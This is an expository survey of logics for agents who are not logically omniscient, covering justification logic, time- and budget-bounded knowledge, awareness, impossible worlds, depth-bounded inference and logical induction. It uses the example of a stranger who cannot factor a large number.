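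Without a limit on the list of which constants justify which axioms, a one-symbol term could stand for an infinite amount of information, and the reasoner would be omniscient again. For some infinite lists, no algorithm can decide whether t justifies F. But no single finite list is enough for all theorems, because there are infinitely many axioms. Artemov and Kuznets therefore include the list in the claim: "if c₁ justifies A₁, c₂ justifies A₂, and so on, then t justifies F". Each derivation uses finitely many axioms, so every theorem has a knowledge claim of this form, and the list counts toward the claim's length.

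In their official proof system, a checked knowledge claim itself counts as a proof of F, so the algorithm for the strong test only has to copy it. That looks like a trick. But in their 2014 paper, Artemov and Kuznets show how to rebuild an ordinary derivation from the term, at least when terms contain no sums and each constant stands for one pattern of axiom. They also examine how much a claim has to include to pass each test:

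| Claim to know F | Information added to F | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KF | none | fails the weak test unless NP = coNP, and the strong test unless P = NP |
| KₙF | the number of reasoning steps, n | passes the weak test if proof length means the number of lines |
| K with a diagram of the derivation | how the steps fit together | passes the weak test if proof length means the number of symbols |
| t : F | also which axioms the derivation uses | passes the strong test |

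In the second row, KₙF counts as n symbols longer than F, so a claim to know something after a million steps is at least a million symbols long.

### Where the cost has gone

An obvious objection is that justification logic only moves the difficulty into the terms, which may be very long or hard to find. If every theorem had a term of length polynomial in the theorem's length, every tautology would have a short proof and NP would equal coNP. If an algorithm could produce a term for every theorem in polynomial time, P would equal NP. Artemov and Kuznets agree that, for a given F, finding a suitable knowledge claim "may not be feasible or even possible".

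Defenders of these logics reply that the difficulty should lie in getting evidence that the reasoner can process. People could state Fermat's Last Theorem for centuries without knowing that it was true. The proof assistant Coq produced a term for the Four Colour Theorem that contains everything another computer needs to verify the proof. Most people could not process that term, so it would give knowledge to the computer but not to them.

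This seems right as an account of what it takes to back up a claim. An auditor who receives t and F can check the claim in polynomial time without knowing how the machine found t. But the logic only establishes that t justifies F, not that a particular agent has t. One has to add that an agent knows F only if it can produce a justification, so that the person who made N can know its factors while the stranger does not. If somebody shows the stranger the two primes, the stranger can multiply them and produce a justification too.

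The tests cover only claims that hold without any assumptions, such as claims to know a tautology. The derivation about the Fermat test also depends on u, v and w, and Artemov and Kuznets leave claims with such assumptions to future work. The tests can cover the factorisation if p × q = N is written as a formula about binary digits. Long multiplication of two 1,024-digit binary numbers involves over a million single-digit products, so a term that records each one has more than a million symbols, which a computer could easily handle.

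This term is the same length whether its owner chose the primes or spent years searching for them. Its length measures how much work it takes to check the answer, not to find it, so we cannot use it to decide whether the stranger should have known the factors.

### Knowing within a given time

In *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories*, Ho Ngoc Duc adds a time to each knowledge claim instead of a reason. KˣF means the agent, if asked about F, can reliably answer "yes" within x units of time. K⁰F means the agent already knows F. A chess player with one minute left can act only on what she can work out in that minute.

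Having more time never reduces what an agent can know, so if KˣF holds and y is larger than x, then KʸF holds. If an agent can eventually derive both F and F → G, it can eventually derive G. But it may already know F and F → G without yet knowing G, so its present knowledge need not be deductively closed.

Duc uses complexity theory to estimate how long an answer will take. Suppose that an agent has a knowledge base of total length m and gets a propositional question of length l. Duc's bound is

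c × P(m) × 2ˡ,

where c depends on the agent's speed and P is a polynomial. The agent goes through the assignments that make the proposed answer false, and checks that each also makes something in the knowledge base false.

This bound is too low if the knowledge base contains variables that do not appear in the question. The agent must try values for those variables too, so the exponent must count them. Otherwise an agent could answer any one-variable question from a large knowledge base in polynomial time, which would imply P = NP. With the corrected exponent, a machine that checks a billion assignments per second needs about a second for 30 variables and more than 36 years for 60.

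One agent can use such an estimate to predict when another will know something, without working out the answer. Predicting that the other agent will *not* know something in time requires a lower bound on the computation needed. Duc's example is public-key encryption, where the sender wants to be sure that nobody without the secret key can read the message soon. But nobody has proved a suitable lower bound for factoring. Duc's logic can therefore support the claim that the stranger's computer will know within a second that N is composite, but not that it still won't know the factors in a year.

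Under Duc's definition, as under algorithmic knowledge, the stranger can know almost at once that p divides N, even if nobody ever writes out p and asks whether it does.

In an earlier paper, Duc proposed that an agent who knows the premises of a valid inference will know the conclusion if she "thinks hard enough". Artemov and Kuznets show that a logic of this kind fails the weak test unless NP = coNP, because the claim does not include the amount of thinking needed. Adding a time limit is not enough to pass the test if the limit is written in decimal. A limit of 2¹⁰⁰ steps takes only 31 digits, so the claim can be short even when every proof is extremely long.

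That verdict seems harsh, because anyone who reads "within 2¹⁰⁰ steps" can see that the agent will never reach F. A time limit helps predict what an agent will do, even though it is not evidence for F. Artemov and Kuznets have a stronger objection to the version in Duc's doctoral thesis, namely that it leaves the cost functions mostly unspecified and does not explain what data the agent would use to calculate them.

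### Evidence with a price

Observations require resources too. In *Knowledge on a Budget*, Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026) label each piece of evidence with the budgets sufficient to obtain it. In one of their examples, a device prints a stream of binary digits, and the budget is the number of digits the agent has time to read. Evidence about the third digit requires a budget of 3, and evidence about the fifth requires 5. A budget of 5 is also enough for both, since anyone who reads five digits has read the third. For a robot that uses battery power on each path it explores, the budgets for two separate explorations are added together instead. Budgets can also be non-numerical, such as sets of user roles in a database.

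In this framework, an agent knows A if it can obtain true evidence for A within one budget and no consistent evidence obtainable within a second budget contradicts that evidence. Belief is defined the same way, except that the evidence may be false. When both budgets are small, the definition describes people who accept a claim on social media after a quick look.

The engineer who installed a composite number seems to fit this description. The supplier's advertisement was easily obtained evidence that the number was prime, and the engineer did not look for evidence against it. But the framework underestimates the work needed to find that evidence. Under one of its rules, if A implies B, any budget large enough to get evidence for A is also large enough to get evidence for B. Reading the number's digits would therefore be enough to get evidence that it is composite, without running a test.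 Likewise, a stranger who reads the 617 digits of N would get evidence for its prime factors with no further computation.

This is not a fault in a theory of databases or robots, for which accessing information may take the most resources. Majer and colleagues set out to model the resources needed for access, not for inference. They do allow tautologies to require resources, and give hard mathematical proofs as a reason. But each tautology implies all the others, so by the same rule they all require the same amount, and the hardest requires no more than "A or not A". Artemov and Kuznets noticed the same problem in an earlier logic of agents with limited resources, where any amount that was enough to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe would also be enough at chess.

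## Logics that limit how far an agent infers

Some logics limit the agent's inferences directly. They must let the agent miss distant consequences of what it believes, but not easy ones. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, check whether the agent can draw the easy ones by asking it a question. Suppose a woman sees heavy snow outside and believes that if it snows heavily, she should wear a winter jacket. If somebody asks whether she should wear one, she can say yes at once. If she couldn't, it would be hard to explain why she puts the jacket on.

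Bjerring and Skipper call a consequence trivial if the agent can reach it by applying rules from a set R at most n times. An experienced logician has a larger n than a first-year student, and perhaps more rules.

### Why easy steps add up

As the example of Fermat's Last Theorem showed, an agent that believes every trivial consequence of its beliefs becomes omniscient, at least about everything the rules in R can prove. This happens for any n of at least 1, because each new line of a proof is one step from the lines before it.

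Dividing the 2,048-bit number N from the running example by its smaller prime factor p takes about 95,000 single-digit multiplications and some subtractions, all of them easy. A stranger who had to believe the result of every easy step would believe that p divides N.

In a logic that limits how far an agent infers, either the agent sometimes fails to believe an easy consequence of its beliefs, or some steps in ordinary proofs are not easy.

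### Lists of sentences and awareness

The simplest way to allow gaps is to list the sentences the agent knows. If the list contains "p" and "p implies q" but not "q", the agent does not know q. Such a list can describe any state of knowledge, but it does not help anyone work out what the agent knows.

In 1988, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed combining Hintikka's possible worlds with a list of the sentences an agent is aware of. On their definition, an agent knows A exactly when A is on the list and is true in every world the agent considers possible. Suppose an agent knows p and knows that p implies q. Then q is true in every world the agent considers possible, but the agent does not know q unless q is on its list. If we add q to the list, the agent knows q immediately, without any reasoning.

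An agent with an arbitrary awareness list may be unable to draw any conclusions. One remedy is to require that an agent who is aware of a sentence also be aware of its parts. Since q is part of "p implies q", the agent in the example would then have to know q. But Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, points out that this requirement is too strong, because the agent must then know the result of every such step, however long the chain.

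Economists often use a version in which an agent is aware of exactly those sentences whose basic concepts it has. This works well for missing concepts. In an example that *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts from Robert Stalnaker, William III of England could consider whether England could avoid a war with France, but not whether it could avoid a nuclear war. The stranger, however, understands division and can read numerals, and so has all the concepts in "p divides N". That sentence is true in every possible world, so this version implies that the stranger knows it.

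### Worlds where logic fails

Hintikka suggested in 1975 that agents also consider worlds that look possible but are not, and Veikko Rantala developed formal models of such worlds. An agent still believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, but some of these worlds are now impossible, and the laws of logic may fail in them. For example, an agent who believes p and "p implies q" may consider possible a world in which both are true but q is not, in which case the agent does not believe q.

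It is difficult to decide which logical laws should hold in impossible worlds. If none do, an agent may believe p without believing anything else that follows from it. If the worlds obey a weaker logic, the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs in that logic. For instance, Hector Levesque proposed a logic in which A and "not A" have independent truth values, so an agent can know p and "p implies q" without knowing q. But an agent that knows A and B still knows every conjunction built from them, however long.

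Bjerring and Skipper add that this description would poorly fit a program that searches for proofs in classical logic. Such a program reasons classically and misses theorems because it runs out of time. Requiring impossible worlds to contain all the easy consequences of what is true in them does not help either, because the argument about chains of easy steps applies to worlds as well as to beliefs.

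Mark Jago accepts that any agent who isn't omniscient misses some trivial consequence, but holds that it is never determinate which one. He compares this to the sorites paradox, where nobody can say which sample is the last red one in a series that shades into orange. Hawke and colleagues note that his models separate blatant impossibilities, such as 2 + 2 = 5, from subtle ones, such as the failure of Fermat's Last Theorem. A moderately competent agent can rule out the blatant ones but often not the subtle ones.

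Bjerring and Skipper reply with the example of a machine that believes only p₁, "p₁ implies p₂", "p₂ implies p₃" and so on, and can apply modus ponens, the rule that leads from A and "A implies B" to B, only once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p₂, which it does not believe, so the gap is determinate. This seems right for a machine with a fixed limit. Human limits are less sharp, so Jago's comparison is more plausible for people. But his view does not explain how an agent can immediately answer "yes" to a question whose answer it did not already believe.

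### Counting the steps

According to Bjerring and Skipper, the question prompts the agent to make the inference. Before the question, she believes the premises but not the conclusion, and she believes both after one step of reasoning. A logic that describes only what she believes at a single moment leaves out her ability to make the inference.

Rasmussen uses operators that mean "after some application of this rule, using this amount of resources". In his example, Mary knows that it is raining and that if it is raining she should wear a rain jacket. After applying modus ponens once, she knows that she should wear a rain jacket. In a longer chain, the resources used at each step add up. Suppose an agent knows "not not A" and "A implies B". Removing the double negation gives A, modus ponens gives B, and joining the two gives "A and B". If these steps take 1, 3 and 1 units of time, the agent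 can know "A and B" after 5 units.

Rasmussen gave axioms for this logic but no models. Solaki's *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (2017) supplied two kinds. One represents each step of reasoning as a move between worlds. The other uses impossible worlds, and Solaki extended it to track the resources that reasoning uses up.

Bjerring and Skipper simply count steps. In their notation, Bp means that the agent believes p, and

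⟨n⟩Bp

means that the agent can come to believe p within n steps. It is true when p can be derived within n steps from what is true at each world the agent considers possible. For example, suppose that "p implies q" and "not q" are true at all these worlds. One step gives "not p", so ⟨1⟩B(not p) is true even if the agent does not yet believe "not p". If the agent needs one step to believe p and two to believe "p implies q", it can believe q after 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.

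A chain of easy steps no longer leads to omniscience, because each step counts toward the limit. An agent that starts with p₁ and the chain of implications can reach p₄ in three steps, but not p₅.

But ⟨n⟩Bp requires only that a short derivation exists, not that the agent can find it. Suppose the smaller factor of N ends in 7. Then the sentence "N has a divisor that ends in 7, between 1 and the square root of N" has a fairly short proof, which is to divide N by that factor. If n is a few hundred thousand, the stranger counts as able to believe the sentence within n steps. Yet the stranger can't say whether it is true when asked, because the question does not include the factor.

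Bjerring and Skipper have much shorter chains in mind, so the search is less of a problem. If ten steps are possible at each point, there are only 1,000 chains of three steps but 10²⁰ chains of twenty. A machine that tried a billion chains per second would need more than 3,000 years to try all the twenty-step chains.

### Limiting nested assumptions

Another approach allows any number of easy steps but limits how deeply a reasoner may nest assumptions. In *An Informational View of Classical Logic*, D'Agostino (2015) distinguishes the information an agent actually has from "virtual information", which the agent assumes only for the sake of argument.

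D'Agostino's account of actual information starts from an observation by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Someone may be unsure whether an animal is a mouse and unsure whether it is a chipmunk, but will still deny that it is both. If they are unsure whether it is a mouse and whether it is in the kitchen, they may have no opinion about whether it is a mouse in the kitchen. D'Agostino therefore gives each statement one of three values: true, false or undetermined. If A and B are both undetermined, "A and B" may be false or undetermined, and "A or B" may be true or undetermined. A conclusion follows at depth 0 if it is true in every assignment of values that obeys these rules and makes the premises true.

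Greater depths allow argument by cases. The reasoner assumes A and derives a conclusion, then assumes "not A" and derives the same conclusion, which it can accept because one of the two assumptions must be true. The depth is the number of such assumptions the reasoner has to nest inside one another. D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay show in *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics* that each fixed depth gives a tractable logic, and that these logics approach classical logic as the depth increases.

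*Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) defines similar levels of belief. At level 0, the agent uses a generalised form of unit propagation, in which it accepts the last remaining alternative once it has ruled out the others. At level k, it may also consider separately the cases where a basic statement is true and where it is false, provided that it can reach the conclusion at level k − 1 in both.

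For example, suppose that an agent looking for a key has three clauses:

1. The key is in the desk or in the coat.
2. The key is not in the desk, or it is in the house.
3. The key is not in the coat, or it is in the house.

Without a case split, the agent can't conclude that the key is in the house, because each clause still has two open alternatives. If the agent looks in the desk and finds it empty, it can infer without a split that the key is in the coat, by clause 1, and therefore in the house, by clause 3.

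An agent who has not looked needs one split to conclude that the key is in the house. If the key is in the desk, it is in the house by clause 2. If it is not in the desk, it is in the coat by clause 1, and therefore in the house by clause 3.

Other conclusions need nested splits. The clauses "a or b or c", "a or not b or c", "not a or b or c" and "not a or not b or c" together imply c. But assuming a reduces the last two to "b or c" and "not b or c", so the agent must also split on b to derive c.

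The amount of computation rises steeply with depth. If there are v basic statements, an agent that tries each of them at every split has to examine up to (2v)ᵏ combinations of assumptions at depth k. The table shows how long this can take for v = 100 on a machine that examines a million combinations per second.

| Depth k | Combinations, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.0002 seconds |
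| 2 | 40,000 | 0.04 seconds |
| 3 | 8 million | 8 seconds |
| 5 | 320 billion | 4 days |
| 10 | 10²³ | 3 billion years |

Klassen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed depth k, reasoning in their logic takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, provided each premise is already written as a list of alternatives, each combining basic statements or their negations. Rewriting a long premise in this form can take exponential time, but they expect many practical knowledge bases to consist of many short facts. With enough depth, an agent can reach every classical consequence of a finite set of premises.

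These logics avoid omniscience differently from those that count steps. An agent at depth 0 may apply modus ponens a million times. But the earlier argument also assumed that every proof consists of easy steps, and these logics reject that assumption. On D'Agostino's account, argument by cases is not easy, because it uses information that the reasoner does not have. Even "A or not A" requires one split into cases, since at depth 0 both A and not A may be undetermined.

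An agent may overlook even an easy consequence, and drawing one takes time. D'Agostino acknowledges both points but sets them aside, so his depth 0 describes what an agent can feasibly extract from its information, not what it has already worked out.

This limit separates the three tasks for N fairly well. If a reasoner has all the binary digits of both factors, it can check the multiplication at depth 0, because each step determines the next digit. The Fermat test also requires no guessing, so it stays at depth 0 if the reasoner already accepts that a remainder other than 1 means N is not prime. However, that calculation has billions of variables when written out as clauses.

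Finding the factors seems to require guessing their digits, and nobody knows how many nested guesses are needed. If some fixed number of nested guesses were enough for every such product, factoring would take polynomial time.

### Choosing a model

Halpern and Pucella compare four of these approaches: lists, awareness, impossible worlds, and algorithmic knowledge, which defines what an agent knows by the answers its algorithm gives. In their most general form, all four can describe an agent that knows exactly the sentences in a given finite collection, even a contradictory one. The awareness model can do this because it allows an agent to consider no world possible. Every sentence is then trivially true in all the worlds the agent considers, so it knows whatever it is aware of.

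The approaches differ once the agent must consider at least one genuinely possible world. In the awareness and impossible-worlds models, the agent then cannot know both A and "not A", because no possible world makes both true. In the models based on lists or algorithms, the agent can still know both.

The two models differ more once probabilities are added. In the awareness model, logically equivalent statements always have the same probability, so the stranger still can't give a probability of one quarter to the claim that the smaller factor of N ends in 7. The model with impossible worlds allows this. If N ends in 1, the stranger can consider four worlds, one for each possible pair of last digits, and give each the same probability without being able to tell which three are impossible.

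Yet the same framework would allow nine tenths, or probabilities for A and "not A" that add up to more than 1. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) imposes more structure by applying the depth limit to degrees of belief. At a low depth, the degree of belief in "A or B" may differ from the sum of those in A and in B, even when A and B are incompatible. As the depth grows, the degrees of belief approach ordinary probabilities.

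Halpern and Pucella recommend choosing a model according to why the agent falls short of omniscience:

- If it lacks a concept, awareness is a natural choice.
- If it lacks computing power and the modeller knows its algorithm, algorithmic knowledge fits best.
- If the algorithm is unknown or unimportant, awareness or a list is simpler. Alice may want to estimate how likely it is that an eavesdropper has decrypted her message, without caring how.
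- If the agent's picture of the situation contains mistakes, impossible worlds are usually better.

They also suggest a way to choose the impossible worlds. People usually describe the situations they consider possible with a few conditions instead of listing them, and may not notice that some of the situations are contradictory. For example, one rule might permit female students to play sports and another might forbid female faculty members from playing. Someone who simply combines the rules will include a situation where a woman is both a student and a faculty member, and so is both permitted and forbidden to play.

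Similarly, someone with ten untested numbers can start with 1,024 worlds, one for every combination of prime and composite. Only one of these worlds is possible, and each number the person tests halves the number of worlds that remain.

### Is computation the fundamental problem?

Hawke and colleagues set computational limits aside because they think the fundamental version of the problem concerns knowledge itself, for any agent. For example, nobody can know that Jones is horrendously late without knowing that he is late. Inference can't explain this, because an agent might fail to make the inference. They propose that a sentence's content includes its topic as well as the worlds where it is true, and that the content of "Jones is horrendously late" already includes that he is late. By contrast, someone can know that 113 guests attended a ball without knowing that the number of guests was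 prime.

They also object to the assumption that reasoning can only add knowledge. In their example, Beth knows Theorem 1 because a reliable tutor told her. She also believes Theorem 2, which is false, because a professor who is usually right told her. Beth then proves that the two theorems are inconsistent. She reasonably begins to doubt her tutor, and so no longer knows Theorem 1.

This is a problem for Rasmussen's logic, which has an axiom that an agent never loses knowledge as it reasons. He defends the axiom only for agents with perfect memory in an unchanging environment, but Beth's case meets both conditions, since she forgets nothing and the theorems do not change.

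Hawke and colleagues' version is more general because it applies to every knower, but a theory of topics does not explain why the stranger can't factor N. Kubyshkina and Petrolo, who use the same idea of topic, define a person as ignorant whether A is true if they don't grasp A's topic or if their information leaves both answers open. The stranger grasps the topic of "p divides N", and that sentence is true in every possible world, so by this definition the stranger is not ignorant whether it is true. A theory of limited reasoners therefore has to treat limited computation as a separate cause of ignorance.

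### Who sets the limit

In most of these logics, the modeller sets the limit. This is true of lists, awareness and the budgets that Majer and colleagues attach to evidence. Bjerring and Skipper say that they "deliberately" leave both the number of steps n and the set of rules R open, so that the framework can describe many kinds of agent. The choice of R affects how far an agent can get in n steps. If a new rule lets an agent apply modus ponens twice in a single step, an agent limited to three steps can get from p₁ to p₇, not just to p₄.

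D'Agostino's limit is arguably the most principled, because depth 0 separates information that an agent has from information that it merely assumes. But where this boundary falls depends on how the logic represents information. Suppose an agent knows that the key is in the desk or the coat, and that if it is in the desk or the coat, it is in the house. D'Agostino's rules give "it is in the house" at depth 0, by a single modus ponens. Klassen and colleagues' logic needs a case split, because at level 0 it can rule out alternatives only by using a definite fact, such as that the key is in the desk.

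No comparable principle determines how far beyond depth 0 an agent should go. Reasoning takes polynomial time at both depth 2 and depth 20, but only depth 2 is practical for a problem with 100 basic statements. Klassen and colleagues say an agent needs a separate mechanism to decide how much effort to spend on a question.

They illustrate the problem with an instructor who tells students that an exam covers only the first five chapters and should be easy. The announcement helps the students decide how hard to search, even though it doesn't answer any exam question. A student who is six nested assumptions into a proof has good reason to go back and look for a simpler one.

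## Probabilities for unproved mathematical statements

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that logic or mathematics already settles. A student who runs out of time halfway through a proof has this kind of uncertainty, as does the stranger who wonders whether the smaller factor of N ends in 7. Some programs handle such questions by searching for a proof within a fixed budget. FairBot, for example, cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that such a program distinguishes only between finding a proof in time and not finding one. A reasoner that has to act without a proof needs something in between, such as a probability.

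### Why every theorem gets probability 1

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a short argument that ordinary probability theory does not allow mathematical statements to have probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is a fact of arithmetic, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is a 7.

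The laws of probability suit uncertainty that comes from missing observations rather than unfinished reasoning. Suppose someone knows which program a computer runs but not what it will output. She may be unsure because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, or because she has not worked out what the program does. Looking at the coin removes the first kind of uncertainty, and Bayes' theorem describes how to revise probabilities after such an observation, but only more thinking removes the second kind.

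People also have to make choices when they are uncertain about mathematical facts. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory recommends computing the digit, which is probably infeasible. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6. Assigning a probability of one half to each value leads to the same choice, since the expected payoff from the digit is then 0.5.

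### Earlier proposals

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that a person's probabilities need to respect an implication only once she knows about it. For example, if N ends in 1, then its smaller factor ends in 7 exactly when its larger factor ends in 3. Someone who has not noticed this may give the two claims different probabilities, but once she notices, she has to make them equal. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what her probabilities should be before she has a proof. Hacking's rule would allow someone to be 90% confident, for no reason, that the smaller factor ends in 7.

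The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and in 1977 he introduced the term "dynamic probability" for an estimate that can change through thinking alone. For example, a chess program's estimate of its chances changes as the program looks further ahead, although the position stays the same. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes an observation that such estimates "cannot obey the standard axioms". The axioms require equivalent statements to have equal probabilities, and determining which statements are equivalent takes computation.

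Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal came from a puzzle about old evidence. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein showed that general relativity explains it, and this counted strongly in favour of the theory. But an ideal Bayesian would have learned nothing from it, since the observations were old and the explanation was a matter of logic. Garber therefore gave the statement "the theory entails the evidence" its own probability, so that discovering the entailment could support the theory. However, his reasoner is still certain of every propositional tautology. One can write the question about the last digit of N's smaller factor as a very long propositional formula about binary digits, so this reasoner would already know the answer.

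In 2004 Haim Gaifman proposed probabilities that are relative to a reasoner's limited resources. They cover a limited set of sentences and need to respect only the logical connections that the reasoner can establish with those resources. The stranger could then give probability one quarter to "the smaller factor ends in 7" and, once somebody writes out p, probability 1 to "p divides N".

No program can compute a probability for every sentence of arithmetic while obeying all the laws of probability and giving every theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 1. If one existed, we could go through the sentences in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, whichever was more probable given those already accepted. The accepted sentences would be consistent and would settle every question of arithmetic, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it, rules out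 a program that produces such a list. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) looks for weaker alternatives but finds no computable function that follows the logical structure of arithmetic in a natural way. A computable function could ignore all the inferential relations between sentences, but then there would be little point in using a logical language.

### Beliefs as market prices

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley developed logical induction, which replaces the single function with a sequence of computable functions that approach the laws of probability over time. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Scott Garrabrant wanted a method that could recognise patterns in what is provable as well as statistical patterns, such as the apparent randomness of the digits of π. Simple algorithms could recognise either kind of pattern, but the two approaches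 seemed incompatible.

The framework has three parts:

- **A stream of theorems.** A slow process publishes proved statements, and the list grows every day. On day n it might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- **Prices.** On day n the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 dollar for each sentence φ, and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%.
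- **Traders.** A trader is a program that produces a strategy for buying and selling each day. On day n it may use a number of steps polynomial in n.

A trader's holdings on day n have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and assignments, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

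For example, suppose that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 by then. From that day on, each share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also profit from sentences that never appear in the stream. Suppose that a share of φ costs 20 cents and a share of ψ costs 30 cents, and that "φ or ψ" is provable although neither φ nor ψ is. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" appears, the shares are together worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment.

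The logical induction criterion weakens the requirement behind a standard argument for the laws of probability. Anyone whose probabilities break those laws is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who knows a logical fact that the reasoner does not can also set up a Dutch book, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. Logical induction requires safety only against betting strategies that a polynomial-time program can produce, and it lets a trader make some money before the prices adjust.

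### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day it does the following:

1. List the traders. Each entry pairs a program with a polynomial time limit, and a program that exceeds its limit makes no trade that day. On day n only the first n traders take part.
2. Give each trader a budget. The algorithm scales down the trader's orders so that it cannot lose more than b dollars under any assignment that is still possible. It does this separately for b = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
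3. Combine all these copies into one fund, in which trader k with budget b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. With these weights the fund can never lose more than $2. If any single trader could exploit the market, the fund could too, because it contains a fixed fraction of that trader's orders.
4. Find prices at which the fund gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars from that day's trades, whichever sentences are true. The fund's gains over all days then add up to less than $1, so neither the fund nor any trader in it exploits the market.

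Suitable prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: any continuous rule for moving the points of a cube around inside it leaves at least one point where it was. Here each point is a list of prices for the sentences that the fund might trade. The rule raises the price of any sentence that the fund would buy and lowers the price of any that it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. When the rule leaves the prices unchanged, the fund makes no trades, except perhaps to buy at $1 or sell at $0, where it cannot profit. The theorem does not provide a way to find such prices, so the algorithm searches for a list that comes close enough.

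The theorem applies only if a trader's orders change continuously with the prices. A sentence can be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would make money at any price. If the trader's orders have to change continuously from buying to selling, there is a price at which it does neither.

As the days pass, the price of such a sentence approaches 50 cents. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) compare this to a person whose friend has a brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that the person will give this very claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. If the person becomes confident that the claim is true, it will be false, and if they become confident that it is false, it will be true. The only stable response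 is a probability so close to 80% that the person can't tell which side of it the scanner will report.

### A distant digit of π

Let the sentence for day n be "digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7". The sentence is short, but computing the digit by known methods takes far longer than a trader has on day n. (Digit number n would be too easy, because a trader could compute it in polynomial time.)

Suppose a tenth of these digits are 7s and no efficient trader can predict which. If the price kept returning to 15 cents, a trader could sell a share, wait for the stream of theorems to settle that digit, and then sell another, gaining 5 cents a share on average. If the price kept returning to 4 cents, a trader could buy in the same way and gain 6 cents a share on average. Waiting for each result keeps the risk bounded while the gains grow without limit, so either trader would exploit the market. The price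 of the day's sentence must therefore approach 10 cents.

"No efficient trader can predict which" has a precise meaning here. Let tᵢ be 1 if the sentence for day i is true and 0 if it is false. A trader can give each day a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which may depend on the prices, as long as the weights add up to infinity. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such choice of weights,

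(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) approaches p.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(φₙ) then approaches p. If 7s were more common on even-numbered days, a trader could bet only on those days, and the prices would have to reflect the pattern. When Oesterheld and colleagues wrote, they knew of no result on whether a fast method could guess distant digits better than chance.

The 10% probability for any particular digit is temporary, and moves to 0 or 1 once the stream of theorems settles that digit.

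### What a logical inductor eventually learns

If an efficient program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Running the program on any one input proves that case. The day-n price of "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 as n grows, perhaps long before anyone could finish running the program on input n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures after enough of them had turned out to be correct.

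The price of the general statement, that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, need not approach $1. If a computable method's probabilities become coherent in the limit, they cannot also approach 1 for every true generalisation.

Prices also come to reflect logical relations between sentences whose truth is still unknown. For example, the smaller factor of a product of two large primes must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. If an efficiently generated sequence supplies one such product each day, the prices of the four sentences stating the possible endings must approach a total of $1, even if nobody can factor the product. Otherwise a trader could make a guaranteed profit by buying or selling one share of each.

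The probabilities are calibrated in a limited sense. If infinitely many sentences are given a probability near 80%, and the proportion of them that are true converges, it converges to 80%. But the proportion may never converge. Suppose that sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that a distant digit of π determines whether the sentences in a group are all true or all false. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. After a group of a billion true sentences, nearly all the sentences it gave 50% will have turned out true, although it made no mistake.

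In the limit, the prices form an ordinary probability distribution. Every theorem has probability 1, and sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. It is a separate question whether perfect coherence is a norm for reasoners who can't reach it.

### Nothing is certain on a given day

All these guarantees concern the long run, so the criterion doesn't ensure that a sentence's price is good on any particular day. Someone could change every price on day 23 to zero, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in one day.

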